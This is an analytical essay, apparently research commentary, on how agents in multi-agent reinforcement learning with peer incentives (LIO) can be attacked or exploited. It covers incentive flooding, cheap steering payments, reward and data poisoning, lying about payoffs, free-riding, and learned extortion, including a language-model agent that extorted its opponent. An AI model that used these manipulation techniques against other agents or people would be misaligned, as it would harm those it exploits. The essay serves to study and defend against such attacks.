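| The recipient leaves by the door at once | 10 | 60 |

These figures are calculated from the published rules, not measured in an experiment. An honest partner can normally make the lever worth pulling by giving the recipient 2, but once the attacker sends its incentive, the recipient loses 196 by pulling the lever instead of staying put. In a four-player game, the two other honest agents could offer the recipient at most 4 between them at that step, too little to offset the loss. In ER(2,1), the attacker is the recipient's only partner, so no other agent can reward it.

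Even for the agent at the door, leaving early is no longer the best plan. It would do better to wait and leave on the fifth step, for a return of about 255. But that requires enough partners at the lever at the right moment, and each of them would lose 1 by moving there. The agent must also be able to tell the fifth step from the first, which it can't do if it sees only where everyone is standing.

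Policy gradient would learn this preference quickly. In an episode with no escape, the returns following the five actions are about 245, 197, 149, 100 and 50, so all five are strongly reinforced. An episode that ends at once reinforces only one action, with a return of 49 or 60. Unlike noise, these updates consistently favor the actions that keep everyone inside, so their effect accumulates and those actions become more probable over many episodes. This fits the reported results, which show some escapes while the agents are still exploring and very few once they have learned.

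The 2026 PIMbot paper comes closer to this account when it discusses the simulations. It attributes the collapse to agents settling into behaviour that makes sense locally but is dysfunctional for the group. Staying put for 245 would be a clear example. But agents can only settle into such behaviour if their policies change, which conflicts with the paper's claim that the gradient is approximately zero.

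### The same problem in reward shaping and imitation learning

This problem also arises in reward shaping, where researchers give an agent extra rewards to speed up its training. One popular method assigns each state a number called a potential, Φ, and adds γ·Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at each step. The method is meant to help the agent learn without changing which policy is best.

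A constant payment of 50 is a special case of potential-based reward shaping. If every state has a potential of −5,000, the added reward at each step is 0.99 × (−5,000) + 5,000 = 50. In a task that never ends, this payment would leave the best policy unchanged. But as *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains, the guarantee fails when episodes end, because a term γⁿ·Φ(final state) is left over after n steps. Here that term depends only on n. The discounted payments total 5,000 · (1 − 0.99ⁿ), which is 50 for a one-step episode and about 245 for a five-step episode.

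A known correction adjusts the potential at the end of the episode. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) notes that it works even when episodes end at different times. For a constant reward, the correction is a final sum that makes the total the same however early the episode ends. A designer can add that sum to a shaping reward, but an attacker has no reason to.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes the same danger in rewards learned from human preferences. If episodes vary in length, adding a constant to the reward can change which policies are best, because it changes whether ending the episode is desirable. The paper suggests that this may partly explain why researchers so often force tasks to have a fixed length.

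The closest experimental evidence comes from imitation learning, where an agent earns rewards for behaving like an expert. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, trained agents on five small grid tasks, such as reaching a square or opening a particular door. In one condition, the agent received the same positive reward, about 0.69, at every step, and it never completed any of the tasks in testing. With a constant reward of −0.69, it always completed the simplest task, succeeded in 25% to 65% of episodes in three others, and never completed the fifth. The agent had learned from the negative reward to end the episode as fast as possible, which helped only when the fastest ending was also the correct one.

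Jena and colleagues call the effect of positive rewards survival bias. They calculate that an agent should prefer looping just short of the goal to finishing if the discount factor is above about 0.62, even when only every second step of the loop earns a reward. Their agents had a value network, which estimates future reward and serves as a baseline, so a baseline doesn't prevent survival bias.

Their constant was the agent's only reward, while recipients in Escape Room still get 10 for escaping and lose 1 for moving. With payments of 50 per step, that difference hardly matters. It would matter for smaller payments. If the attacker pays c per step, staying for five steps is worth 4.9c and leaving at once is worth c + 10, so staying is better whenever c is above about 2.6. For the agent that has to pull the lever, any positive constant makes things worse. A constant of 2, which is within LIO's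 own limit, makes staying worth 9.8 and pulling the lever for an immediate escape worth 1. The attacker probably didn't need 50, and this weakens the case for relying on a limit on payment size alone. (An attacker that pays only for chosen actions has still more control.)

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Survival bias looks like the main cause of the collapse, with noise making it worse. Nikkhoo and colleagues' experiment can't confirm this, because Escape Room has both variable-length episodes and learners without a baseline. Changing one of these at a time would separate the two effects.

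| | Episodes can end early | Episodes have a fixed length |
|---|---|---|
| **No baseline** | Noise and survival bias, as in the published attack | Noise only |
| **Accurate baseline** | Survival bias only | Neither, so the attack should fail |

If the gradient really were zero, recipients would stop learning in all four cases.

The five-round Prisoner's Dilemma can test the effect of noise alone, since its length is fixed and LIO's agents there have no baseline. A closer comparison would keep Escape Room but continue the incentives after an escape until five steps had passed. Staying put would then be worth 245, pulling the lever 244 and leaving by the door 255, which restores the original differences of −1 and +10 relative to staying put. If the group still collapsed, noise would be the cause.

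The share of runs that succeed could also help distinguish noise from survival bias. If noise made each agent in this version of ER(2,1) commit at random to one of the three places, one agent would end up at the lever and the other at the door in 2/9 of runs, so about 22% should finish with a working group. Survival bias in the ordinary game should instead push nearly every run towards failure. This comparison is rough because real policies also depend on where the other agents are. Ten runs would also be too few to measure such a rate well.

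To test survival bias alone, researchers could reduce the noise in ordinary Escape Room by giving the recipients a value network or by normalising returns (subtracting their average and dividing by their spread). Neither change would make a short episode worth as much as a long one, so the group should still learn to stay inside.

The attack should do little lasting damage in Cleanup, which has a fixed limit of 50 steps and uses actor-critic agents that already subtract a learned value estimate. It could still disrupt early training, because the value network would have to learn to predict up to about 1,975 in discounted incentives before the subtraction could cancel them.

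The easiest way to test the zero-gradient explanation would be to reverse the sign of the payment. At −50 per step, staying put in Escape Room is worth −245, pulling the lever for an immediate escape −51, and leaving at once −40. A zero gradient would leave the agents as frozen as before, but survival bias in reverse should make them hurry to escape. In that case, an attacker who imposed enormous fines to sabotage the group would instead teach it to cooperate.

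## How little must an attacker pay to steer what others learn?

A constant incentive of 50 is a wasteful attack because the recipient gets it whatever action it takes. An attacker that rewards only one specific action can reverse what a partner learns while staying within LIO's limit of 2.

### Outbidding an honest agent in Escape Room

Suppose in ER(3,1) an honest agent wants to leave by the door, a second agent is learning whether to pull the lever, and the third is the attacker. The honest agent offers the maximum reward of 2 for pulling the lever, which leaves the second agent with a net gain of 1. The attacker then has to offer a reward only slightly larger than 1 for staying put.

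| Payments in force | Recipient pulls the lever | Recipient stays put |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 0 |
| Honest agent pays 2 for the lever | 1 | 0 |
| Attacker also pays 1.1 for staying put | 1 | 1.1 |
| Attacker instead deducts 1.1 for the lever | −0.1 | 0 |

The honest agent can't respond by offering more, since it is already at its maximum. With a second honest agent, the two could together offer 4 for the lever, a net gain of 3, which an attacker limited to 2 can't match in a single step.

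Over a whole episode, the attack gets cheaper, because an escape would end the payments for staying put. Suppose the honest agent is waiting at the door and the attacker pays c for each step the recipient stays put. If the recipient can count steps, any c between about 0.01 and 1 makes it best to collect four payments and pull the lever on the fifth step. The group still escapes, only later. But if the recipient has to use the same probability p of pulling the lever at every step, its expected return is

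J(p) = [p + (1 − p)·c] · Σₖ (0.99·(1 − p))ᵏ, with k running from 0 to 4

At p = 0, the slope of this curve is 4.90 − 14.60c, which turns negative when c passes about 0.34, and the recipient then does best never to pull the lever. So about a third of a point per step, a sixth of LIO's limit, could be enough to keep the group inside. These figures come from the rules of the game, not from an experiment. In ER(2,1), where no honest partner offers a competing payment, the attacker can withhold the payment that would have made pulling the lever worthwhile.

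Deducting 1.1 for pulling the lever also reverses the recipient's preference, and it costs the attacker less once the recipient has learned to stay put. The attacker pays a bonus whenever the recipient does what the attacker wants, but imposes a fine only when it doesn't. With three agents, Yang and colleagues never let the share of random actions fall below 30%, so an agent tries each of the three places at least 10% of the time. If the recipient stays put except when a random action moves it, a bonus of 1.1 costs the attacker 0.88 per step on average, and a fine of 1.1 costs 0.11. These costs matter if payments are real transfers or if the group limits each agent's total. Otherwise, an attacker that has deleted LIO's penalty for giving rewards can ignore them. A fine also requires the attacker to go outside LIO's reward range of 0 to 2.

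Small rewards for the wrong action would be hard to distinguish from an honest agent's mistakes. In Cleanup, an attacker could reward its partner for firing the cleaning beam and missing. The honest apple-collector eventually rewarded such misses too.

### What a promise costs

Game theory has a formula for the price of moving players to a chosen outcome. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, consider an outsider that can't change the rules of a game or fine the players, but can commit to paying them according to what they all do. They assume very little about the players, only that none of them uses a dominated strategy (one that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse). To make outcome z the only one such players would reach, the outsider must actually pay

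k(z) = Σᵢ maxₓ [Uᵢ(x, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ)]

Here Uᵢ is player i's payoff, x is any strategy it could use instead, and z₋ᵢ means that everyone else plays z. Each term is the most that player i could gain by abandoning z while the others keep playing it.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an attacker doesn't need to give any incentives to get mutual defection, but must give a total of 2 per round to get mutual cooperation, because each player would otherwise gain 1 by defecting. Getting one player to cooperate while the other defects takes an incentive of 1, which is also the threshold at which a LIO recipient starts learning to cooperate.

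The same formula gives the amount an attacker must pay to sabotage cooperation. If no one pays anyone in a single round of ER(3,1), no agent gains by moving alone, so the attacker can keep everyone at the start by paying 0. The honest agent's offer of 2 for the lever raises the required payment to 1. Honest incentives in LIO therefore make cooperation worthwhile and also increase the amount an attacker must pay to disrupt it.

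A price of zero means that z is a Nash equilibrium, an outcome from which no player can gain by changing its strategy alone. The outsider can then bring z about by promising payments it never has to make. Monderer and Tennenholtz illustrate this with two agents that each choose a fast or a slow service provider. An agent alone on the fast provider gets 6, and an agent alone on the slow one gets 4. If both choose the same provider, each gets half as much (3 on the fast one or 2 on the slow one). The outsider promises agent 1 a bonus of 10 if both choose fast, and promises agent 2 a bonus of 10 if both choose slow. Fast is now better for agent 1 whatever agent 2 does (13 against 4, or 6 against 2), and slow is better for agent 2 whatever agent 1 does. They choose different providers, so the outsider owes nothing.

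A saboteur could use the same trick. In a single round of ER(2,1), it could promise each agent 11 for staying put while the other pulls the lever. If the partner pulls the lever, staying is worth 11 and going to the door only 10. If the partner does anything else, staying is worth 0 and moving loses 1. Both agents therefore stay put, which blocks the escape, and the saboteur pays nothing because neither pulled the lever. This works only if the agents know the terms and trust the saboteur to pay, and if the saboteur can see what they did.

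### Learners respond to the payments they receive

A LIO recipient never observes the terms of an incentive. It learns from the numerical rewards it receives, so a promised reward can affect it only through the rounds in which that reward is due.

Suppose two learners in the provider game have settled on the wrong arrangement, with agent 1 on the slow provider and agent 2 on the fast one. A reasoning agent 1 would compare 13 with 4 and switch at once. If agent 1 is a learner that chooses fast with probability q, and its policy has a single parameter, the expected policy-gradient update is proportional to

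q·(1 − q)·(13 − 4)

At q = 0.5 this is 2.25. At q = 0.001 it is about 0.009, and at q = 0 the promise has no effect, whatever its size. Agent 1 must try the fast provider and the outsider must pay the 10 before any learning can happen.

Random exploration makes some of these payments inevitable. Suppose the two agents facing the saboteur's promise of 11 have learned to stay put but still choose at random 10% of the time. Each then tries the lever in about 3.3% of rounds, so the saboteur owes the two agents a combined average of about 0.7 per round for as long as they explore.

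Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, work out how much a mediator must pay to steer players who are no-regret learners. The mediator watches them repeat a game for T rounds and can only add to their rewards. A learner's regret is how much more it would have earned by always playing the single strategy that was best in hindsight, and "no-regret" means that its average regret per round shrinks to zero.

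No fixed total budget is enough if the game goes on long enough. No-regret learners can keep making mistakes as long as the mistakes become rarer, so they can eventually use up any fixed sum. But the total can grow more slowly than the number of rounds. To steer players to a chosen equilibrium in a one-move game, a mediator pays each of them a little for the target action and compensates them when the others deviate. Leaving out constants that depend on the game, the average payment over T rounds shrinks like T^(−1/4), from 0.1 per round over 10,000 rounds to 0.01 over 100 million, while the total rises from 1,000 to 1 million.

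Games with several moves are harder to steer if the mediator sees only the moves the players actually make. Zhang and colleagues prove that no constant limit on the payment per round is enough in general for these games. Their method needs the limit to grow with the number of rounds T, like T^(1/8). A cap such as LIO's could therefore obstruct this kind of steering, although the proof concerns the worst games and doesn't show that the cap would protect Escape Room.

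Zhang and colleagues want to steer players towards good equilibria, but their method works for any equilibrium the mediator picks, including one where everyone stays at the start. Unlike in their setting, honest agents in LIO make payments that change which outcomes are equilibria, and these payments keep changing as the agents learn. LIO agents in Escape Room also never stop exploring, so their average regret doesn't fall to zero, and an attacker's average payment would probably level off above zero.

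Language models that read a contract before they act, as in the *CoopEval* experiments, are closer to Monderer and Tennenholtz's players. An attacker might be able to steer them with a promise that it never has to keep or never intends to keep.

### Punishing every departure from a target

In most reward-poisoning theory, the attacker chooses a target policy for each agent and lowers the rewards only when agents depart from it. The attacker therefore changes the rewards less as the agents learn to follow the target. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* defines an attack as successful if the number of departures from the target grows more slowly than the number of steps T, and as efficient if the total size of the attacker's changes does too.

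If the attacker can set rewards to any value, it can always do both. With true rewards between 0 and 1 and H steps in an episode, it can replace the reward for every unwanted action with −H. Such values would be easy to spot, but an attacker that must keep average rewards between 0 and 1 has a harder problem. Suppose the target action already earns an agent 0. The attacker can't push the average reward for any alternative below that, and if it raises the reward for the target action instead, it must keep doing so at every step indefinitely. The proof that changing rewards alone sometimes fails uses games like this.

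The paper also gives a condition under which changing rewards alone does work. When an agent departs from the target at step h, the attacker lowers its reward to

target action's reward − η − (H − h)·Δ

The small margin η makes the departure immediately worse. The last term accounts for the better states that the departure might lead to, and Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest average rewards in the game. The result must not fall below 0. In a five-step game, Δ must therefore be less than a quarter of the target action's reward at the first step, and in a 50-step game less than 1/49 of that reward. An attack might still succeed without meeting this condition, which is so strict for long episodes that few realistic games would satisfy it.

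An attacker that can also change actions avoids the problem. When an agent picks an unwanted action, the attacker sends the target action to the environment in its place and then sets the agent's reward to 0. The next state is the same whatever the agent picked, so it has nothing to gain later by departing from the target, and the fine only has to outweigh the reward at the current step. This mixed attack doesn't require any knowledge of the game or of the agents' algorithms, beyond a target policy that always earns a positive reward. For m agents whose regret is at most R(T), the expected cost is at most

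2·m·R(T) / R_min

where R_min is the smallest average reward that the target policy gives any agent. With three agents, a regret of √T and an R_min of 0.5, the attacker changes at most 12,000 points of reward and action over a million steps, or 0.012 per step. If the attacker knows only its own reward function and has to discover the best target first, both its cost and its losses can still grow more slowly than the number of episodes K, in proportion to K^(2/3). The paper proves this for one particular learning algorithm.

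A LIO agent attacking its peers can only add a number to another agent's reward. It can't replace that agent's action or erase a reward from the environment. LIO recipients don't check the size of an incentive, however, so the attacker is in the easy case. A large enough penalty for every unwanted action should make up for not being able to change actions, provided the attacker sees enough of the state to know which action it wants. The missing check on size is therefore more serious than the flooding attack alone suggests.

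### Some decision problems resist cheap poisoning

An attacker may also fail because of how a task ties the rewards for different actions together. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test for this in linear Markov decision processes. These problems have one learner, and each action in each state has a list of numerical features. The rewards and the chances of reaching each next state are linear in those features.

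Linearity can protect a learner from an attacker that wants it to prefer a particular action. Suppose three actions have the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½). Whatever weights the features get, the third action's reward is the average of the other two, so no linear rewards would justify preferring it to both.

The general test searches for altered reward weights, within a size limit, that leave rewards along the target policy unchanged, so the attacker has nothing to alter once the learner complies. The weights must also make the target action beat every alternative by some margin ε in every state the target policy visits. A computer can find the largest possible ε efficiently. If it is positive, an attacker that knows the problem can steer any no-regret learner at a total cost that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. If it is zero or negative, the cost grows in proportion to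 the number of episodes, even against a standard algorithm with no defences.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried the test on simulations of a running robot, a car that has to climb a hill and a pendulum. These tasks aren't linear, so the researchers first trained a network to find features that made them approximately linear. The approximation varied between runs, so the same task could come out as vulnerable or robust. They collected 100 versions of each kind and attacked each for up to 20,000 episodes, for example to make the robot run backwards. When the test predicted success, the learner adopted the attacker's policy in 97% to 100% of versions, depending on the task. When it predicted failure, the learner didn't adopt that policy in 88% to 93% of versions. The test therefore predicted the outcomes well for these approximations, but a robust version doesn't prove that the original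 task is robust.

LIO agents probably don't have this kind of protection. In Escape Room, the lever's reward doesn't have to be an average of the rewards for the other places, and a giver can set a separate payment for each place. The theorem also covers only a single learner, with no competing payments from others.

### Creating a false equilibrium in stored data

Some agents learn from a fixed set of past games instead of playing new ones. *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker that edits these records before two players learn from them. The games are zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is always the other's loss. The attacker wants both players to believe that a chosen pair of strategies is the only Nash equilibrium, so that they can't settle on another. In a zero-sum game, a pair is the only equilibrium exactly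 when each player would do worse by switching strategies alone.

In matching pennies, for example, each player shows heads or tails. The row player wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. In the true equilibrium, both players choose at random and break even. If the attacker wants both players always to show heads, the row player already does better by matching, but the column player would switch to tails. To prevent this, the attacker must make the row player's recorded reward higher for heads against tails than for heads against heads.

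With one record per outcome and a required margin of 0.1, the attacker could lower the heads–heads reward from 1 to 0 and raise the heads–tails reward from −1 to 0.1. The total change is 2.1, the smallest that works, and both values stay within the game's normal range. Two players that treat the records as accurate would then show heads every time, and the column player would lose 1 per round because, in the altered records, it has no better choice.

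For larger games, Wu and colleagues find a low-cost set of changes with a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. The cost depends on the amount of data, and the same attack costs 210 if the players average 100 records of each outcome. Averages for rarely recorded outcomes are easier to shift, but a cautious learner allows a wider margin of error for them, and the false equilibrium has to hold across that whole margin. The attacker needs to know only roughly how the players learn.

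This attacker changes both players' rewards at once, before learning begins. A LIO agent has to act during training and give each recipient a separate incentive. It can also reward or punish an action only after the recipient tries it, whereas an attacker with access to stored data can rewrite the result of every recorded action.

### Lying about one's own payoffs

An attacker may not have to pay or alter anyone else's reward at all. In McMahan, Chen and colleagues' *Inception* (2024), the attacker lies about what it wants, and the victim draws the wrong conclusion about what it will do. The victim chooses the row in this game and the attacker chooses the column, with the victim's payoff first:

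| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 5 | 1, 0 |
| **Down** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

The attacker never gets anything from playing right, so a victim that knows the true payoffs expects left and plays down, which gives the attacker 0. If the attacker convinces the victim that it prefers right, the victim plays up. The attacker then plays left and gets 5, while the victim gets 0 instead of 1. The attacker gives up nothing by lying. The lie works because the victim assumes that other players are rational and so predicts their actions from their reported payoffs. McMahan and colleagues show that an attacker can efficiently compute the best lie of this kind, in which one of the attacker's strategies appears to be its best choice whatever the victim does.

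The victim could limit the damage by ignoring the report and choosing up or down with equal probability, which guarantees it 0.5 whatever the attacker does. But the attacker would still play left and average 2.5, compared with 0 when the victim knows the truth.

The decentralised version of LIO has a similar weakness, because each giver must know or estimate the recipient's rewards. If a recipient in Escape Room could report that pulling the lever carries a penalty of 1.8 instead of 1, an honest giver using the smallest effective incentive would offer slightly more than 1.8. The recipient would gain about 0.8 extra every time. DRIVE, which uses reported reward differences to set incentives, depends on honest reports even more directly. The *Inception* attack itself assumes a victim that infers likely actions from reported payoffs, which the policy part of a LIO agent doesn't do.

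People can gain by lying to their own agents. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies people who report their payoffs to a learning program that plays for them against other people's programs. In one example, two firms choose how much to produce. The market price is 1 minus their total output, and each unit costs a firm ½ to make.

| Costs the firms declare to their agents | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 |
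|---|---|---|
| Both declare ½, the truth | 1/36 | 1/36 |
| Firm 1 declares 3/8, firm 2 declares ½ | 1/32 | 1/64 |
| Both declare 2/5 | 1/50 | 1/50 |

When firm 1 understates its cost, its agent produces too much. That alone would hurt the firm, but the other agent responds by producing less, which more than offsets the loss. When both firms declare a cost of 2/5, neither can gain by changing its declaration, and both are worse off than if they had told the truth. The lies recreate a Prisoner's Dilemma among the agents' owners.

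In another example, lying can make both players better off. One player has a row that is best whatever the other does, and honest agents settle on an outcome worth 2 to that player. If it exaggerates how much it likes the other row, its agent sometimes plays that inferior row, which leads the other agent to a more favourable column and can raise the player's true average payoff towards 3.5. When both players misreport, their payoffs approach 3 and 4, which is better for both than honesty. In games like matching pennies, each player can usually gain if it alone misreports, but once neither wants to change its report, both earn what they would have earned honestly.

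In the two-firm game, honest reporting is a stable choice for both firms only if at least one of them would produce nothing under honest reports, or if neither has production costs. Kolumbus and Nisan's results concern repeated games between no-regret learners, so they don't transfer directly to LIO. Still, they describe how an owner can influence other agents without an incentive channel. The owner changes the reward its own agent learns from, and the other agents adapt to the resulting behaviour. Leaving incoming payments out of that reward is one such change.

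## What does an agent gain by influencing others while ignoring their incentives?

An attacker can exploit LIO by leaving the incentives it receives out of its own reward, which Nikkhoo and colleagues call partial communication. Its policy then learns from extrinsic reward alone, while its incentive function still learns, as in LIO, which incentives make the other agents more useful to it. The attacker doesn't have to send any unusual incentives.

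Nikkhoo and colleagues ran this attack 10 times each in two Escape Room games, ER(2,1) and ER(4,2), and in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. The attacker consistently earned more than its partners in all three games. In Escape Room, the attacker's group also reached the best joint reward sooner than an honest LIO group did.

| | Episodes, all agents honest | Episodes, one attacker | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
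| **ER(4,2)** | 14,000 | 10,500 | 25% |
| **ER(2,1)** | 20,000 | 12,500 | 37.5% |

### Why the group learns faster

The 2023 paper reports the speed-up without explaining it. According to the 2026 PIMbot paper, honest agents can get caught in "reciprocity traps", where each keeps adjusting to the others' changing payments instead of learning the task. An agent that ignores payments is supposed to stabilize the group, because the others can adapt to its fixed strategy. The paper adds that the effect held across 10 random seeds in tasks with enough redundancy, meaning the group can finish even if one agent refuses to help.

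This explanation has problems because the attacker's strategy isn't fixed. Its policy and incentive function both keep changing as it learns. Redundancy doesn't fit the results either, since the saving was larger in ER(2,1), which the same paper classes as non-redundant.

A simpler explanation is that the attacker's presence determines the roles. Pulling the lever never earns extrinsic reward, so an agent that ignores payments has no reason to learn it and will end up at the door. In ER(2,1), two honest agents can divide the roles in two ways, and each may be paying the other to pull the lever. With an attacker, only one division remains, so the partner has nothing to negotiate. In ER(4,2), the attacker reduces the possible pairs of lever-pullers from six to three, so the honest agents must still work out which two of them will pull the lever. That would explain why the saving was smaller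 there.

Yang and colleagues' experiment with a version of Escape Room gives this some support. Only one agent could use the door and only the other could pull the lever. A LIO agent at the door, paired with an ordinary policy-gradient learner at the lever, quickly converged to a joint return near 9. The rules differ too much from those of the ordinary game to compare speeds directly. A better test would be to assign roles to honest LIO agents in the ordinary game and see whether they save as many episodes.

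### Is it an attack if the group benefits?

Nikkhoo and colleagues list faster convergence among the positive effects of manipulation. They are right if the measure is joint reward, but the attacker also changes which agents get that reward.

If roles are assigned at random among honest agents, each has the same expected extrinsic reward. In ER(2,1) that is 4.5 per successful episode, half of the total of 9. An attacker that always takes the door gets 10 and leaves its partner with −1, so the partner is 5.5 worse off on average. The earlier escapes don't make up for this, because the partner also loses 1 in each of them. In ER(4,2), two agents can leave by the door while two pull the lever, for a total of 18, or 4.5 each. If the attacker always takes the door, the other three share 8, or about 2.7 each. Rewards from other agents reduce the lever-pullers' loss, though an honest giver can send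 at most 2 per step.

The benefit also disappears if too many agents ignore payments. At least M of the N agents must still respond to them, so at most N − M can ignore them. In ER(2,1), that limit is one agent. If both ignore payments, they become ordinary policy-gradient learners, which never solved the game.

Partial communication therefore seems best described as free-riding, since the attacker relies on others to follow a rule that it breaks. Whether it is also an attack depends on whether the group has agreed that recipients must respond to incentives. LIO's algorithm prescribes that they respond, but a designer could reasonably want agents that turn down some payments.

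### In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the partner loses more than the attacker gains

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, no division of labour benefits the group. An attacker that learns only from extrinsic reward gains 1 by defecting, whatever its partner does, and incentives from the partner can't change that. The attacker can still reward the partner for cooperating. If the partner does so while the attacker defects, the attacker's extrinsic reward is 0 and the partner's is −3, compared with −1 each under mutual cooperation. Nikkhoo and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may fail to produce the best joint outcome in this game, and they report no convergence times for the game.

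An honest agent can produce the same result. Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent, which had not been altered to exploit others, with an ordinary learner, and the joint reward was near −3. The ordinary learner had no incentive function, so the LIO agent received no incentives and learned from the same rewards as an agent that ignores them. In effect, this experiment tested partial communication three years before PIMbot named it.

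With payments counted, the learner does better by cooperating than by defecting, so its own learning won't correct the loss. But the LIO agent profits only because its payments weren't deducted from its own reward in this experiment. If they had been, it would have had to give up slightly more than 1 per round, say 1.1, leaving it with −1.1 and the learner with −1.9. The LIO agent would then have done worse by exploiting the learner than under mutual cooperation, which gives it −1.

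That calculation assumes that the giver must keep rewarding the other agent. In the fixed-role Escape Room, the incentives given to the agent at the lever eventually averaged less than the 1 it lost by pulling the lever, so its average reward, incentives included, ended up between −1 and 0. It could have had 0 by staying put. Yang and colleagues again cite the lasting effect of early incentives, and add that the agent was exploring less over time, so it might never go back to staying put. An honest giver that learns to avoid unnecessary incentives can therefore end up giving its partner too little to make up for its loss.

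### Shaping another agent without payments

Researchers call it opponent shaping when an agent takes account of how its behaviour will change what another agent learns. LIO does this with payments. LOLA, the older method that Yang and colleagues compared it with, does it through ordinary actions. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, have agent 1 maximise the return it expects after agent 2's next learning step:

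V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ · ∂V₁/∂θ₂

Here V₁ is agent 1's expected return, θ₁ and θ₂ are the two agents' policy parameters, and Δθ₂ is the step agent 2 would take to increase its own return. That step depends on agent 1's policy. For example, if agent 1 cooperates only after agent 2 has cooperated, agent 2's update shifts towards cooperation. LOLA includes this effect in the gradient, whereas an ordinary learner treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment.

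In the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, two ordinary learners averaged −1.99 each per round, close to constant defection. Two LOLA agents averaged −1.04, mostly by playing tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. When a LOLA agent met an ordinary learner, it got −1.28 and the learner got −1.54. The learner did better than with another ordinary learner, but the LOLA agent took the larger share of the improvement, much as the attacker does in Escape Room. Foerster and colleagues describe LOLA as "a way to exploit a naive learner".

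LOLA also assumes that the other agent is an ordinary learner, even when it is another LOLA agent. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape its opponent without adapting to being shaped. This behaviour closely resembles partial communication, except that it comes from a mistaken assumption instead of a deliberate change.

In the game of Chicken, two players each choose to swerve or go straight. Going straight earns 1 if the other player swerves, but if neither swerves, both lose 100. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi et al., 2022) tested LOLA in this game and found that it tended to go straight to force the other player to swerve. This worked against most learners, but when two LOLA agents played each other, they averaged about −86 each.

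### How extortion works

William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered in 2012 that a player in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma can impose a fixed relationship between its own long-run payoff and its partner's. Surprisingly, the player needs only a simple strategy based on the previous round, as *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains. Strategies that impose such a relationship are called zero-determinant strategies, and some are extortionate.

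Suppose an extortioner cooperates 80% of the time after its partner cooperates, and never after its partner defects. If the partner cooperates in a fraction y of rounds, the extortioner cooperates in a fraction 0.8y. In this game, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2, starting from −2 each. The long-run averages are therefore

extortioner: −2 − 0.8y + 2y = −2 + 1.2y

partner: −2 − y + 2·(0.8y) = −2 + 0.6y

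The extortioner gains 2 for every 1 that the partner gains over mutual defection, whatever the partner does. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* defines extortion by this ratio. The partner does best by cooperating every time, which earns it −1.4 and the extortioner −0.8. A learner that treats the extortioner as fixed will therefore learn to cooperate fully, although each would get −1 if both always cooperated.

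The extortioner can demand more by cooperating less often. Its partner still gains from cooperating as long as the extortioner reciprocates more than half the time. At exactly half, a fully cooperative partner would get −2, no more than it could get by always defecting, and the extortioner would get −0.5.

Extortion works only if the partner gives in. If the extortioner is also learning, a partner that refuses to cooperate leaves it with a payoff of −2 and a reason to offer better terms. Lu and colleagues suggest that an agent aware of this could punish an extortioner until it changed its policy. *Outlearning extortioners* similarly argues that "unbending" strategies can foster fairness and cooperation.

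### Agents that learn extortion by themselves

Lu and colleagues' method, Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), plans further ahead than LOLA's single learning step. It treats each episode as one move in a larger game. After every episode, the partner learns as usual and M-FOS chooses its own next policy. M-FOS maximizes total reward over 100 such episodes, so it can accept a low reward in one episode if the partner's learning then leads to higher reward later. It needs no model of the partner's learning algorithm, although in the Prisoner's Dilemma it observes the partner's current policy.

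| Pairing in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary learners (Foerster and colleagues) | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and an ordinary learner (Foerster and colleagues) | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| The extortioner above and a full cooperator | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| M-FOS and an ordinary learner (Lu and colleagues) | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS and LOLA (Lu and colleagues) | −0.73 | −2.09 |

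The ordinary learner did worse against M-FOS than it would have done by always defecting. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating enough, then alternated between an extortion-like policy and plain defection. The learner changed its policy only slightly after each episode, so it was always adapting to a policy M-FOS had already dropped. Against a partner that could see M-FOS's next policy and work out the best response, M-FOS settled on something close to zero-determinant extortion and averaged −0.71.

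The result against LOLA is less secure. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with two optimisation methods and reported the better outcome for each pairing. M-FOS exploited LOLA when trained with a genetic algorithm, but the two agents cooperated, scoring −1.03 and −1.02, when M-FOS was trained with a policy-gradient method.

M-FOS learned to extort without being programmed to, which *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes as unexpected to the researchers. Other work has found the same behaviour. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) trained agents against ordinary learners and compared the resulting policies with extortion formulas. Across 64 runs, the formulas fitted the learned policies well and random policies poorly. Weis and colleagues froze an agent that adapts to its partner within an episode and trained a new agent against it, and the new agent learned to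 extort the frozen one. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, a language-model agent averaged 3.96 per round while its opponent averaged 0.1, again less than the opponent would have received from mutual defection.

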